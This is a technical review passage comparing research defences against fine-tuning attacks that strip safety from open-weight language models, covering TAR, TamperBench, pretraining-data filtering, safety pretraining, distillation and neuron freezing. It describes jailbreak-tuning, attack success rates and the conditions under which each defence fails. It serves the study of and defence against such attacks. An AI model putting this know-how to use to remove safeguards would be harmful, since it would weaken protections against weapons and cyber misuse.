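TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced in 2024, rehearses the attack during training. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard and repeats these steps:

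1. Copy the weights θ and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is.
3. Update the original weights in the direction that would make the attacked copy safer, while limiting changes to ordinary behaviour.

If attack(θ) stands for the weights after the attack, TAR minimises

λ · L_safety(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ)

averaged over several kinds of attack. L_retain combines the usual next-token loss with a penalty for changing the residual stream on harmless text. An exact gradient would have to pass back through all 64 attack steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, attack(θ) = θ + δ, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

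The choice of L_safety matters a lot. When the developers rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for a few steps, after which the attack recovered. They got better results by making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about each next token of dangerous text, and this uncertainty eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps, on a Llama-3-8B chat model. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25. The last column covers MMLU questions on other subjects, without and with TAR.

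| Dangerous subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

An earlier method, RMU, also brought biosecurity accuracy down to about 31%, but the attacks raised it to 65%. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but it lowered accuracy on other subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Its protection was less consistent against attacks that used LoRA or some learning rates not used in training.

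Refusal was much harder to protect. After tampering, 63.9% of jailbreaks worked on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### What other teams found

TamperBench is the broadest test of such defences, and no model's refusals survived all nine of its attacks. Hossain and colleagues used two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack on the activations. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak prompt, produced the highest harmfulness score in 14 of the 21 models.

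They measured lost ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. Without the limit on this loss, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B was one whose score had dropped from 59% to 18%, so it would have been of little use to a criminal. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for other abilities. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, maths and programming each fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

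Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, using the settings from the original papers, and applied them to three models with seven or eight billion parameters, two of them chat models. With four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, which is about the level of guessing. The attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

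Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86.

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues find that attackers can undo ordinary safety training, and training meant to remove knowledge, within dozens of training steps. Papers on tamper-resistant methods often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best of them last only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from counting examples instead of steps, since 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make only about 300 steps. The methods that last longest also tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

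### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TamperBench covers only defences that protect refusal. Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They searched the pretraining text for documents with at least two terms from a keyword list. Their strictest filter dropped all of these documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to put the harmless documents back.

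The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and the team saw no net drop in performance on tests unrelated to biology.

"Deep Ignorance" attacked models pretrained on filtered data by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

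The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so the need for computing power wouldn't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the need for good training data might, because the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

This result looks very different from the one in SpecDef's comparison of defences, where a Deep Ignorance model lasted only 126 steps at one learning rate. The training data probably explain much of the difference. SpecDef trained on questions from the same multiple-choice test it used for scoring, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so a model can improve without learning much biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone.

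A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences worked once the model was fine-tuned and then given the relevant text along with the questions.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

Refusal is a behaviour, so a developer can't produce it just by leaving facts out of the training data. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues added safety lessons to the pretraining text. They scored web pages for harm and had a language model rewrite risky ones with explanations and context. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into short moral lessons. They also tagged harmful passages so that a special decoding procedure could steer the model away from similar text. Attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, succeeded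 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8% with standard pretraining, but over-refusal rose modestly.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several variants of these models on harmful data and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because only a small number of documents contain them. Complying with a harmful request doesn't require such precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost anything. Casper and colleagues draw the same distinction in their review.

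A model can also infer harmful answers from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models trained on facts about invented drugs. Some harmless texts gave a drug's effects, including dangerous ones, which a patient might reasonably ask about. The harmful texts named a drug that would cause a given injury. A model trained without any of the harmful texts, then fine-tuned on harmless data, still answered 43.2% of harmful requests. Removing every mention of dangerous effects cut that rate to nearly zero, but also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

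Their alternative, published in June 2026, is to make the model check its own text regularly. They split the pretraining text into pieces of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict from a small safety classifier after each piece. An "unsafe" verdict also names the type of harm and is followed by an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop there. Later instruction training uses the same format and adds a verdict on the user's request at the start of the answer. With the invented drugs, this cut harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2% and kept accuracy on harmless questions at 75%.

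Li and colleagues then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens of web text. After hostile fine-tuning, attacks on it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with more than 75% for both SafeLM and a model with standard pretraining.

The result depended on two aids. The team mixed about 30 examples from each model's original instruction training into the attacker's data. For the reflection model only, they also changed the prompt template so that every answer began with the marker that opens a verdict. The table shows the reflection model's attack success rate, in per cent, with and without these aids.

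| Fine-tuning data | Both aids | Neither aid |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless maths problems | 0.00 | 20.75 |
| Harmful answers | 7.00 | 79.50 |

A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service could apply both aids. An attacker who has downloaded the weights has no reason to apply either, and Li and colleagues say their method fails in that case. Pretraining does seem to add some protection where the aids are available. A model that learned to write verdicts only during instruction training also kept writing them after harmless fine-tuning, but it soon stopped under hostile fine-tuning.

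### Copying pretrained safety into a finished model

Pretraining a model again is far too expensive for most developers. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to finished models instead. In their method, published in October 2026, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer to a prompt taken from SafeLM's safety data. At each token, SafeLM (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training minimises

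Σ p_student(t) · log(p_student(t) / p_teacher(t))

over the tokens t that the student rates most likely. Because the student writes the answers, the teacher corrects the mistakes that this student actually makes. A second loss, with a weight of 30%, trains the student on ordinary and safety instructions to preserve its other abilities.

The table shows what happened when Shang and colleagues fine-tuned several 1.7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K for one pass through the data. Attack success is the average over four sets of harmful requests. Ability is the average score on MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande and a common-sense test, measured before that fine-tuning.

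| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after instruction training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Standard model, ordinary safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| Student trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Student trained on its own answers, ordinary teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| Student trained on its own answers, SafeLM as teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

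The method needs both a safety-pretrained teacher and answers written by the student. With either one missing, the student lost as much safety as a model with ordinary safety training. SafeLM itself was the most durable, but it is a weak model, scoring close to chance on MMLU and the common-sense test. The main results don't include over-refusal, which matters because much of the teaching material consists of refusals.

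The benefit was smaller in larger models from another family. After the same fine-tuning, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 11.9% of the time with the method and 16.7% with ordinary safety training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 11.6% and 18.7%.

The advantage disappeared when enough of the training data was harmful. Shang and colleagues replaced part of GSM8K with harmful answers and tested the 1.7-billion-parameter student on a different set of requests. With 10% harmful data, the student answered 51.0% of the requests harmfully, compared with 57.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. With 20% or more, the two models did not clearly differ, although SafeLM still answered only 23.2% harmfully at 20%.

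The same approach can transfer a teacher's lack of knowledge. With a Deep Ignorance model as the teacher, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on dangerous biology rose only from 31.3% to 32.0% after training on GSM8K. When RMU was used to remove the knowledge instead, the same training raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.3%. However, RMU preserved more general ability, with an average score of 56.9 compared with 51.4 for the model taught by Deep Ignorance.

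### Freezing the units that matter for refusal

Anyone who trains a model further can also protect its existing refusals. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) looked for the neurons and attention channels that matter most for safety. They scored each unit by how much its activation varies across a set of texts and how large its outgoing weights are. Units that score high on safety data and low on general data count as safety units.

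In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, these units made up only 1.3% of the total. Removing them raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% but lowered general ability by just over one point. Li and Kim then froze these units, along with another 6% that serve both safety and general ability, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a highly harmful answer.

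| Model and data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 7.5% frozen | All safety and shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing roughly halved the damage in Llama-2 but helped much less in Llama-3, where Li and Kim also froze the first 12 blocks. The restriction in the last column is much heavier than it sounds, because shared units make up about 70% of Llama-2. Li and Kim doubled the number of training passes for the frozen models, which then fitted the new data at least as well as the ordinary ones.

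### Which comparisons with structural changes are fair?

For refusal, the closest comparison is between freezing and ROSI, the edit that strengthens the refusal direction. Both teams trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on Dolly, and without protection it then complied with 17% to 19% of harmful requests. Applying ROSI before training kept this to 1.4%, while freezing 7.5% of the units kept it to 10.6%. ROSI's result is much better, but the two are hard to compare because the teams used different harmful requests and judged the answers differently. The ROSI experiment also used LoRA, whereas in the freezing experiment Li and Kim trained the unfrozen weights directly.

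For dangerous knowledge, TAR and SpecDef were tested against the same biology attack, and only SpecDef resisted it at every learning rate. SpecDef also reduced the model's abilities far less than TAR did in its developers' own tests, but it also blocks harmless training.

Results after training on GSM8K are harder to compare across studies. This training barely changed refusal in Cao and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised attack success by 16 points in a Llama-3-8B that Shang and colleagues had safety-trained themselves. The starting models differ by more than the five-point gain from distillation, so a fair test would have to apply the edit and the distillation to the same model.

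Distillation also takes more compute than ROSI. It requires a training run in which the teacher scores every answer the student generates, while ROSI needs no gradient descent.
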